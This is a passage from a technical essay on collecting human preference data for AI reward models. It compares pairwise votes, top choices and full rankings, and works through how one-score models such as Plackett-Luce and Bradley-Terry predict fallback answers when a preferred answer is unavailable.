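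Asking the same person the same question twice provides different information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50–50 vote could come from people who answer at random, from two groups with firm opposing views, or from people who have no preference but have to pick something. Anonymous votes can't distinguish these cases. Repeated questions can measure how much of the disagreement is stable, using the relation

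disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ / 2.

Here τ is the variance across people of each person's average answer, with votes for the two options counted as +1 and −1. If everyone answers at random, different people disagree 50% of the time, people contradict their own earlier answers 50% of the time, and τ is 0. If two equal groups have firm opposing views, different people still disagree 50% of the time, but nobody contradicts their own earlier answer, so τ is 1.

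Repeating a question wouldn't distinguish the spread population from the split one, because everyone in both has a fixed ranking and would give the same answer again. It can still show how carelessly people answer, which would help a developer correct the linked votes described above. This estimate assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their stable taste. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the developer will overestimate how firm their views are.

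Saravanan and colleagues also show, using only simulated data, that letting people decline to choose reveals how many have no clear preference. This matters for fallbacks because it makes sense to offer different people different replacements if they have firm opposing views about B and C, but either will do if they have no preference.

Developers could also group votes by type of annotator. In the split population, each half votes unanimously on every pair, so a developer who knew which half each vote came from could work out both rankings. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that developers can't learn the average reward across user types from anonymous votes, but that even minimal information about annotators can help. With full feedback from every type, a developer can learn the best single policy for the whole population.

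But the groups have to reflect the tastes that matter, and grouping people by household facts alone did not achieve this in the car data. If tastes still differ within a labelled group, pairwise votes leave the same uncertainty there.

Some developers may already have the information they need. When they split longer rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, all the pairs from one ranking come from one person. If a developer labels each pair with an anonymous number for its ranking, it can count how often people who ranked A first ranked B second. Mixing the pairs together without these numbers loses that information.

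## What top-choice answers and full rankings each reveal

Splitting a ranking into anonymous pairs loses information. We can measure this loss by counting how many independent numbers each kind of question reveals about a population, assuming that everyone has a fixed ranking and reports it accurately.

### Counting what each format settles

Three options can be ranked in six ways. The shares of people who hold each ranking add up to one, so five numbers describe the population completely. Pairwise votes give three numbers, one for each pair. Top choices from every menu give the same three, plus two more from the menu of all three options, where the third share follows from the other two. Top choices therefore give five numbers, which are enough to work out the share of people who hold each ranking. *A framework for analyzing rank ordered data with application to automobile demand* uses this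 link between first choices and rankings to study demand for alternative-fuel cars in Shanghai.

Four options have 24 possible rankings, so describing how often each ranking occurs takes 23 independent numbers. Pairwise votes supply six. Top choices add two for each of the four menus of three options and three for the menu of all four, for a total of 17.

| Options | Top choices from the full menu only | Pairwise votes | Top choices from every menu | Full rankings |
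|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 49 | 119 |

For n options, the last three columns are n(n − 1)/2, (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 1, and n! − 1. The gap between top choices and rankings therefore grows quickly with n, although choosing a fallback for one missing option requires only a few of these numbers.

### What one removal shows

Suppose option j disappears. Anyone who picks k from the remaining menu prefers k to everything else, except perhaps j. Some of these people prefer k to j as well, and they are exactly the people who pick k from the full menu. The others prefer j to k, so they rank j first and k second. Subtracting one group from the other gives

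P(k | menu without j) − P(k | full menu) = share of people who rank j first and k second.

If B gets 30% of choices from A, B and C, and 60% when A is missing, then the difference, 30%, is the share of people who rank A first and B second. If A's share of the full menu is 50%, B's diversion ratio is 30/50, or 60%. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use this subtraction with three options to identify the correlated probit.

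The calculation needs both menus because more top choices from the full menu would measure A's popularity more precisely but not show what A's choosers would pick if A were removed. To cover the removal of any one of n options, a developer needs the full menu and n shorter ones, each missing a different option.

One ranking question provides the same information, because the developer can directly count how many people put A first and B second. It also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people. In the example above, if 1,000 people rank all three options, the standard error of the 60% figure is about 2.2 percentage points. If 500 people choose from all three and another 500 choose between B and C, the standard error is about 5.4 points. Split this way, the survey would need about 6,000 people to match the precision of the rankings.

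The subtraction also checks the assumption of fixed rankings, because a result too far below zero to be chance violates regularity, as decoy effects do.

### When a second option disappears

A similar formula applies when two options are missing. The share of people who rank A and B in the top two places, in either order, and C third is

P(C | without A and B) − P(C | without A) − P(C | without B) + P(C | full menu).

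In *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, Doignon and Saito (2022) derive the formula for any number of missing options. They also cite Jean-Claude Falmagne's 1978 theorem that some population of fixed rankings reproduces every top choice if none of these sums is negative.

The words "in either order" mark the limit of what top choices can reveal. Suppose A and C are short answers, B and D are long, and everyone ranks A and B above C and D. Here are two possible populations.

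| Population | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tastes | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Crossed tastes | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

With steady tastes, people who prefer the short answer in one pair also prefer it in the other, while with crossed tastes they prefer the short answer in one pair and the longer one in the other. On every possible menu, each answer gets the same share of top choices in both populations. If A and B are both available, each gets half the choices. If only one of them is available, everyone chooses it. If neither is, C and D get half each.

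The populations also agree on the first fallback, because everyone who chose A moves to B when A disappears. But if B disappears too, A's original supporters all choose C in the steady population and D in the crossed one. *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2024) credits this example to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who published it in 1998.

A person's ranking can be drawn as a path from the full menu to the empty one, removing their favourite remaining option at each step. Top choices from every menu show how many people take each step, but not which steps belong to the same path. In both populations, everyone reaches the menu containing only C and D, half by removing A and then B, and half by removing B and then A. Half then remove C next, and half remove D. The counts can't show whether the people who ranked A first prefer C or D.

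The count of 17 comes from the same map. Doignon and Saito prove that the number of independent quantities is the number of roads minus the number of junctions, plus one. Four options give 32 roads and 16 junctions, so there are 32 − 16 + 1 = 17 independent quantities.

This matters when an assistant remembers that a user first asked for A, then accepted B, and has now lost both. Full rankings would show what such users tend to want next, which anonymous top choices would not. None of this matters for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer.

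Outside knowledge can sometimes supply what top choices leave out. If the developer knows that a taste for short answers carries over from one pair to the other, the crossed population is impossible and the top choices are enough. Economists call a general version of this assumption single crossing. It requires that people can be ordered, here from those who most like short answers to those who most like long ones, so that for every pair of options the preference switches at most once along the order, and always towards the longer answer.

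Such assumptions rule out many rankings. Chambers and Turansick show that single crossing allows at most 7 of the 24 rankings of four options. They also prove a limit on how many rankings can be permitted if top choices are always to reveal how many people hold each one. The maximum is 18 of the 24 rankings for four options and 50 of the 120 for five. With nine options, more than 99.5% of the rankings must be excluded. Permitting only a few rankings doesn't guarantee that top choices will reveal how many people hold each one, since the two populations above use only four rankings between them.

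The alternative is to collect richer data. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a recent result that data called "random binary choice paths" are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. Full rankings are also enough if people report them accurately.

### Do people rank the lower places carefully?

The Plackett-Luce model treats each place in a ranking as a new top choice among the remaining options. If the model is right and people take equal care over every place, fitting it to only the first choices should give the same coefficients, apart from chance, as fitting it to the whole rankings.

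Chapman and Staelin reported in 1982 that the coefficients that fit people's top choices often don't fit the lower places in their rankings. Using more places gives the analyst more data, but they judged the lower places to be noisier. They recommended adding places only as long as a statistical test found no change in the coefficients.

Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that coefficients often shrink steadily as the analyst includes lower places in the ranking. Growing noise would produce this pattern, because a logit measures score differences relative to the noise. If an option leads another by 1 on this scale, it wins 73% of the time. If the noise doubles, the lead shrinks to 0.5 and the option wins 62% of the time. Hausman and Ruud therefore proposed a model in which the noise can differ between places in the ranking.

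Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi found in 1992 that some coefficients shrank at lower ranks, but the constants for particular options could grow. More noise alone would shrink all the coefficients and constants in proportion, so they allowed that people might use a different decision process for the lower ranks.

These studies led many researchers to conclude that ranking is tiring and that people stop thinking hard after the first place or two. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, reply that careful people can produce the same pattern. In one of their examples, three options have average utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and everyone ranks them in exact order of personal utility. The example differs from Plackett-Luce only in that the variation between people follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one.

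| Data used in the fit | Score of the best option | Score of the middle option |
|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 2.33 | 1.30 |
| Full rankings | 1.97 | 0.95 |

Nobody has made a mistake, but the scores shrink by 15% and 27% because the model mispredicts second choices. In this population, 68.6% of people choose the best option, 24.7% the middle one and 6.7% the worst. From these shares, the strength-over-total rule predicts that 79% of people who choose the best option rank the middle one second. The true figure is 70%. An analyst who trusted the rule would think the second choices looked too random and might blame the respondents.

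If people fill in the lower places carelessly, a developer should give those places less weight, but if the model is misspecified, discarding them would remove evidence that its fallback forecasts are wrong. Yan and Yoo show that misspecification can produce the pattern, but their example can't show how much of it comes from carelessness among real respondents. Both could easily be present in the same survey.

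The subtraction from earlier in this section could help separate them, because it doesn't depend on how the noise is distributed. A developer would ask one random group to rank all the options and another to choose from the menu without A. In Yan and Yoo's example, 73% of people would pick the middle option if the best one were missing, 48 points more than pick it from the full menu. That gain matches the 48% who rank the best option first and the middle one second. If people filled in second place at random, the two figures would differ.

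If the two groups disagree, the reason may be that only the people who ranked the options saw A. The experiments with unavailable beers suggested that seeing A may change how people compare the rest. To separate this effect from carelessness, the developer could show a third group all the options, mark A as unavailable and ask for a top choice.

Careless rankings create a bias that more data can't fix. Suppose 90% of the people who choose A prefer B to C, but three in ten of them pick their second place at random. The rankings will then show 78% for B (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%). The comparison of two menus avoids this bias because it asks everyone for a top choice only. The greater precision of rankings may be worth some bias in a small study, but in a large one it makes sense to check at least a sample of prompts with the shorter menu.

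Better statistical methods can also reduce dependence on the Plackett-Luce formula. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*, propose an estimator that doesn't require a particular noise distribution. With partial rankings, it allows some people's choices to be noisier than others'. With full rankings, it also allows tastes to vary between people and the noise to be correlated across options. However, halving the error of its basic version takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most standard methods.

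### Asking for the second choice

A developer who mainly needs to know people's second choice can ask them directly. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority often surveys customers this way, much as General Motors surveyed car buyers, with questions such as "if this supermarket were to close, where would you shop?" Conlon and colleagues cite a survey of second choices among soft drinks that took a week and cost less than $200.

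The question measures the diversion ratio directly without making people rank options they would never consider. It should include the reason the answer was removed, because someone might name a close paraphrase if the answer were merely unavailable but not if it turned out to be wrong.

People's stated second choices may also differ from what they would choose in practice. Conlon and colleagues think observed choices may be more credible, and suggest looking at what shoppers choose when a product goes out of stock or randomly changing the search results they see. An assistant that offers several answers could do something similar by hiding one from a random group of users. This would mimic a filter that silently blocks an answer, while asking users for their second choice is closer to what happens when a user picks an answer and then loses it.

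### Asking for the best and the worst

Best-worst questions ask people to pick the option they like most and the one they like least. They became popular partly because extremes seem easier to identify than the order in the middle. With three options, the answers give a full ranking. With four, they don't show which of the two middle options is the second choice, so they don't identify the fallback.

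The table shows what each question reveals about a person whose favourite of four options is A.

| Question | Possible answers | What the person takes without A | What the person takes without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Best and second-best | 12 | Known | Known unless B was second |
| Best and worst | 12 | One of two options | Known unless B was worst |
| Full ranking | 24 | Known | Known |

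Asking for the second-best option takes the same number of clicks as asking for the worst, and is clearly more useful when only one option is removed. The worst option can help after two removals. In the steady population above, people who choose A name D as the worst option, and in the crossed population they name C. One best-worst question would therefore distinguish the two populations, which top choices from every menu can't do. Asking for the second choice wouldn't distinguish them, because everyone who chooses A names B in both populations.

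A single set of scores may not explain both the best and worst choices among written answers, although analysts often assume that whatever makes an option attractive also makes it unlikely to be the worst. An annotator might pick the best of four answers for its clear explanation and the worst for a single dangerous error. The worst choices would then show which answers to avoid, but not how to order the acceptable ones.

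Best-worst answers are also harder to check against the assumption of fixed rankings. For top choices, Falmagne's theorem guarantees that some population of rankings fits the data if the sums are all non-negative. Colonius (2024), in *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations*, cites a 2023 result by Jean-Paul Doignon showing that the corresponding sums for best-worst choices give no such guarantee when there are four or more options. A dataset can then pass the check even though no population of fixed rankings could have produced it.

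Full rankings may well also take annotators less time per pair than separate comparisons, since long answers can take much longer to read than to order. Someone who ranks four answers reads four and settles six pairs, while six people who each vote on one of those pairs read twelve answers between them. Asking for only the best and second-best saves little reading, because the annotator still has to look at all four answers, but it spares them from choosing between the other two, which they may not care about.

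### When there is no preference to report

Every question so far assumes that people have preferences before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the people who judge AI answers often don't. Their evidence comes from ratings, not rankings, in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once.

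In PRISM, 20% of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, some prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings for these prompts, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, the maximum, and a reworded version at 0.

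Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. These proportions don't apply to annotations in general, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. They also based their labels partly on the content of the exchange, which helps explain why they attributed all the inconsistent ratings of bland exchanges to missing preferences.

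An annotator's scores can change while their ranking stays the same. They might score more generously one day than another and still put four answers in the same order. PluriHarms offers some support for this, since people reversed the order by more than 15 points in only 8% of 392 cases where one of two prompts should have been rated more harmful. But those prompts differed meaningfully. When two answers are about equally good, a forced ranking records an order even if the annotator has no preference.

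Inconsistency may also bias the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A model that only allows for more noise in the lower ranks would not correct a bias like this.

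Screening annotators won't easily solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological information did little to predict who would be inconsistent, and the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks. It is also unclear whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve reward models. People who change their minds about difficult cases may have good reasons, and a developer who drops them could lose a real point of view.

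A practical compromise for choosing fallbacks is to ask annotators for the best answer, then the second-best, and let them mark the rest as about equal. They should also be able to decline to name a second-best. If many people who choose A decline, the system can use another criterion, such as speed or cost. If most of them name B, and those asked again a week later still do, the developer has much better grounds for using B when A is unavailable.

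## How a one-score model learns from pairs, top choices and rankings

Top choices and full rankings contain more information than pairwise votes about which answer people would choose if their favorite were unavailable. But a model that gives each answer a single score can't store most of that information, and training it on top choices or rankings can make its scores worse.

### When more answers on the screen reverse the scores

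Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with a population of two types. Suppose 60% of people want a detailed answer, 40% want a short one, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. A language model writes several answers, and each person picks one of the kind they want, choosing at random if there is more than one. The developer then fits the strength-over-total rule to these picks.

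The reward model correctly scores detailed answers above short ones when each screen shows two answers, but the scores can reverse when it shows more. If the model starts with the same score for both kinds, it predicts that people pick at random, so detailed answers should win in proportion to their share of the answers shown. If they win less often than that, raising the short answers' score improves the fit.

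Let k be the number of answers on a screen and ζ the probability that the language model writes a detailed one. On screens that contain both kinds, the average share of detailed answers is

F = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

The short answers score higher if the share of people who want detail is below F. For pairs, F is always one half, so any majority is enough to avoid a reversal. The table shows how large the majority must be on longer menus.

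| Answers on each screen | 60% of sampled answers are detailed | 80% are detailed | 90% are detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| 4 | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| 9 | 60% | 77% | 84% |

If 80% of the sampled answers are detailed and 60% of people prefer detailed answers, the two kinds of answer get equal scores with three answers in each set, and short answers score higher with four. The risk is therefore greatest for developers whose language model already writes mostly the popular kind of answer. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO fails under the same condition. In a best-of-N system with reversed scores, blocking the top answer would not help, because every short answer would rank above every detailed one.

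Xu and colleagues also tested this on real text in 2023, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. One training set had 800 screens with one answer from each model, and the other had 800 with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, and was instructed to choose a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time in both sets.

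The researchers used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to train a separate reward model on each set, then tested both models on new pairs of answers. The model trained on pairs matched the simulated annotators' preferences about 70% of the time. The model trained on groups of four answers matched them less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The reversal happens because the single GPT-3.5 answer got about 30% of the picks, while the three GPT-4 answers shared the other 70%, or about 23% each. The strength-over-total rule can match these shares only by making the GPT-3.5 answer about 1.3 times as strong as each GPT-4 answer. At that strength it would win 56% of pairwise votes, but it actually wins about 30%.

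This demonstration is clear, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs. The instructions to GPT-4 created the two types. GPT-4 also wrote three-quarters of the answers on each screen, which put the threshold at 75%, just above the 70% that favoured them. Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results but present only this one.

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with human annotators. In the closest later test, by Bakshi and colleagues, adding a related model's answer shifted AI judges' choices much less than a perfect copy would have. A full reversal probably requires answers that people treat as nearly interchangeable, which seems most likely when one language model answers a simple question several times. Products can easily collect such data. Xu and colleagues give the example of a customer-service tool that suggests several replies and records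 which one the human agent sends.

Some methods trained on pairs can still favor an idea because it has more wordings. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the language model's log-probabilities as scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings and 40% prefer one with 100. Training on their votes makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. But the second has ten times as many wordings, so the language model expresses the more popular idea only 15/115, or 13%, of the time.

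### One population in three formats

Xu and colleagues explain the reversal with three fixed answers, y1, y2 and y3. Sixty percent of the population like y1 and y2 equally and prefer both to y3. The other 40% prefer y3 and like y1 and y2 equally. Everyone breaks ties at random. Since y1 and y2 are equally popular, they get the same strength, which can be set to 1, and y3 has strength s.

**Top choices.** The 60% divide evenly between y1 and y2, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The strength-over-total rule matches these shares exactly with s = 40/30 = 4/3. When y1 disappears, the rule gives y2 a share of 1 / (1 + 4/3), or 43%.

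**Pairs.** Voters split evenly between y1 and y2, and y3 gets 40% of the votes against either. Bradley-Terry matches all three results if y1 and y2 each have weight 1 and y3 has weight s = 40/60 = 2/3. This gives y2 a share of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 60% against y3.

**Full rankings.** Random tie-breaking produces four rankings: 30% of people report y1, y2, y3; 30% report y2, y1, y3; 20% report y3, y1, y2; and 20% report y3, y2, y1. The Plackett-Luce model gives a ranking the probability

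P(ranking) = product over places k of [exp(r(option in place k)) / sum of exp(r(j)) over the options j in place k or lower].

Each ranking with y3 last therefore has probability 1/(2 + s) × 1/(1 + s), and each ranking with y3 first has probability s/(2 + s) × 1/2. Leaving out a constant, the average log-likelihood is

0.4 ln s − ln(2 + s) − 0.6 ln(1 + s).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 1.2s² + s − 0.8 = 0, whose positive solution is s = 1/2. When y1 is removed, the model predicts a share of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 67%, for y2.

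| Training data | Strength of y3 | Predicted share of y3 among all three | Predicted share of y2 without y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choices | 4/3 | 40% | 43% |
| Pairs | 2/3 | 25% | 60% |
| Full rankings | 1/2 | 20% | 67% |
| True figure | – | 40% | 60% of everyone, 100% of those who chose y1 |

The top-choice model predicts the full menu correctly but ranks y3 above y2, so it picks the wrong fallback. The pairwise model predicts every pair correctly but gets the full menu wrong. The model trained on rankings picks the right fallback but predicts both shares incorrectly.

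The fitted model makes two errors that balance each other. It predicts that 20% of people rank y3 first, when 40% do, so its prediction is 20 points too low. It also predicts that a third of the 60% who start with y1 or y2 rank y3 second, when none of them do. That third is 20% of all people, so this prediction is 20 points too high.

The 67% figure is closer than 60% to the 100% of displaced choosers who want y2, but more rankings would not raise it. In the rankings, everyone who puts y1 first puts y2 second, but a model with one score per answer can't represent that pattern.

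### Splitting rankings into pairs

If the developer splits those rankings into pairs, each ranking yields one comparison of each pair. The data are then the same as if people had compared the pairs separately, and the fitted strength of y3 returns to 2/3.

OpenAI split its InstructGPT rankings this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) says that rankings were a faster way to collect comparisons. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer in a ranking of K appears in K − 1 pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. Without the averaging, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four. Processing the pairs together also saves computation, because the model scores each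 answer only once.

The most common practice, according to Lambert, is still to reduce richer judgments to a chosen and a rejected answer. Some developers have tried to keep more of the information. Meta, for example, added a margin to Llama 2's loss to encourage a bigger score gap when annotators expressed a stronger preference, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

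Top choices are harder to convert into pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest turning a choice from a longer list into several pairwise votes, though they warn that this may have other flaws. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) describes the usual method, called rank breaking. If someone picks a from a, b and c, the developer records that a beat b and a beat c. This works if people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model.

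Splitting top choices into pairs doesn't repair the example. The 30% who pick y1 count as votes for y1 over y3, and the 40% who pick y3 count as votes for y3 over y1, so the strength of y3 is 4/3 again. The 30% who pick y2 also prefer y1 to y3, but their top choices don't show it. Full rankings do, so splitting them into pairs corrects the problem.

### The full likelihood against split pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats each pair as a separate vote, even though all the pairs come from one person. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared this method with fitting the Plackett-Luce formula to whole rankings. They assumed that the formula is true and that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the true weights as data accumulates,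 but fitting whole rankings is more precise in large samples.

Their simulations used 10 to 500 rankings of either four or nine answers. As the number of rankings grew, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine answers.

The advantage is small when the answers are equally good. In that case, standard large-sample formulas imply that the split method needs about 4% more rankings to match the full likelihood's precision with three answers, 6% more with four and 14% more with nine. That advantage has to be weighed against any bias from a wrong model, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. In the example with y1, y2 and y3, the full likelihood overstates y2's share by nearly seven percentage points however many people rank the answers.

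But splitting isn't always more accurate when the model is wrong. In the 45–40–10–5 population from earlier, 55% of people prefer B to C. Both methods wrongly put C ahead, but splitting predicts that only 39.5% prefer B, while the full likelihood predicts 46%. A developer could fit both models and test them on held-out direct votes between likely fallbacks.

Zhu and colleagues also show that choosing the answer with the highest fitted score can go badly wrong when some answers have few comparisons. They construct a case with four answers in which the average loss from this rule never falls below 0.1, however large the dataset. They propose lowering the scores of answers that the data covers poorly. Suppose B scores 1.0, give or take 0.2, and C scores 1.2, give or take 0.8. A cautious system would compare the lower ends, 0.8 and 0.4, and choose B. This could be especially useful for fallbacks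 if annotators mostly compared them with the answer that has disappeared.

### What recent listwise methods add

Listwise methods train on several answers at once. Lambert notes that Starling, an early family of open models, used one, the Plackett-Luce loss, but says no variant of reward modelling has become settled best practice.

Theory has not given developers a clear reason to switch. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier performance guarantees for ranking feedback do not improve with longer lists and can get worse. According to Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee and colleagues prove that longer rankings can help if the developer chooses informative options, but find that splitting the rankings can work better in practice.

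Katkuri and colleagues compared full rankings with pairs on three simulated robot tasks: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that can read images, ranked three, four or five pictures by how close the robot was to finishing. The researchers trained one reward model on the full rankings and another on rankings of the same length split into pairs, then used each model to train the robot. The table shows the success rate averaged over the three tasks, with five runs per task.

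| Pictures in each ranking | Plackett-Luce | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 54% | 48% |

Separate comparisons of two pictures, with the same number of requests to the language model, averaged 55%. A ranking of five pictures implies ten comparisons, but the extra comparisons brought no clear benefit. Plackett-Luce did significantly better than split pairs on only one task, pressing the button with five pictures (26% against 7%, p = 0.045), and that difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.405).

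With five runs per task, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also used a single AI judge and a fairly objective question, so it doesn't test what happens when people want different things. Still, its results suggest that changing the loss function alone is unlikely to produce a large, reliable improvement.

Katkuri and colleagues also cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that both models become fragile when votes are nearly unanimous, though Plackett-Luce less so. For example, if A and C each beat B 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts an even split between A and C. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, it predicts that A beats C 91% of the time. A few careless votes in comparisons with a very weak answer could therefore change the prediction for two good fallbacks.

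Another approach adds information about how strong each preference is. In *ResponseRank* (2025), one version of this method matched the standard Bradley-Terry model's final score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs, but response times were not a useful measure of strength. Even a version trained with random strength signals beat the standard model on a test set from MultiPref, the source of the training data, so some of the improvement there probably came from other changes to the training. The random version had no such advantage on RewardBench 2.

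Some newer reward models read several answers together. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes one that scores all the answers in a single pass. Its training data has 436,000 examples, 35.1% of which rank more than two answers. The computation needed stays nearly constant as the number of answers grows, whereas scoring them separately takes more with each one. The developers shuffle the answers during training so that the model doesn't learn to favour a position.

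If a model reads the answers together, one answer's score may depend on the others, so it is not necessarily a one-score model. When the top answer disappears, the developer should score the remaining answers again instead of reusing the old scores. The developer could also check how often their order changes.

### Letting people reject every answer

A ranking shows which fallback is better but not whether any fallback is good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds a "none of these" option and measures each answer's score relative to it. The threshold for rejection depends on the prompt, since people may tolerate small errors in a story but not in a factual answer.

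Suppose "none of these" has strength 1, and answers A, B and C have strengths 4, 1.5 and 0.5. If A disappears and the system offers only B, people would accept it 60% of the time. If B disappears too, they would accept C only a third of the time, so the system might do better to say it has no good answer.

Near-copies can also distort this threshold. Suppose 60% of people would accept an answer and 40% would reject it. If they see one such answer, its fitted strength is 60/40, or 1.5. If they see three equivalent versions and split evenly among them, each version gets 20% of the choices while "none of these" still gets 40%, so each version's strength is only 0.5. The same answer goes from acceptable to unacceptable only because copies of it were added. The paper considers IIA a tolerable approximation in its setting but says that tasks with correlated alternatives would need a richer model.

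### Which format suits which model

Pairwise votes are the safest default for a standard one-score model when everyone needs the same replacement. Full rankings split into pairs are a good alternative if annotators can rank the answers carefully, but neither method guarantees the right order when the model is wrong.

The full Plackett-Luce likelihood makes most sense when people broadly agree and their differences are mostly random. A developer with rankings can check this by fitting the model once to the first places and once to the pairs obtained by splitting each ranking. In the example with y1, y2 and y3, the strength of y3 would be 4/3 in one fit and 2/3 in the other, a clear warning that this condition may not hold. When the two fits agree, the full likelihood can give slightly more precise estimates from the same rankings.

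Top choices from longer lists are the riskiest data for a one-score model. In the two-type example, showing equal numbers of each type removes the bias, provided the developer can identify the types. With two detailed and two short answers on every screen, each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and each short one gets 20%, so the fitted strengths have the correct ratio of three to two. Balancing the types is harder when answers differ in many ways at once. Showing only one answer from each group of near-copies is a simpler precaution.

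The same top choices are much more useful for a model that allows correlated tastes, such as the probit that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied. In the example, a nested logit that puts y1 and y2 in the same nest, with λ close to zero, can match both the pairwise votes and the top choices. It also correctly predicts that everyone who chose y1 will switch to y2 when y1 is removed.

Full rankings suit models that predict a particular user's second choice, such as a model with several types of people, provided that the developer keeps each ranking intact. The developer can also split a copy of the data into pairs to train an ordinary reward model, then use its scores when everyone needs the same replacement and the model trained on full rankings when the system has a record of which answer a user has just lost.
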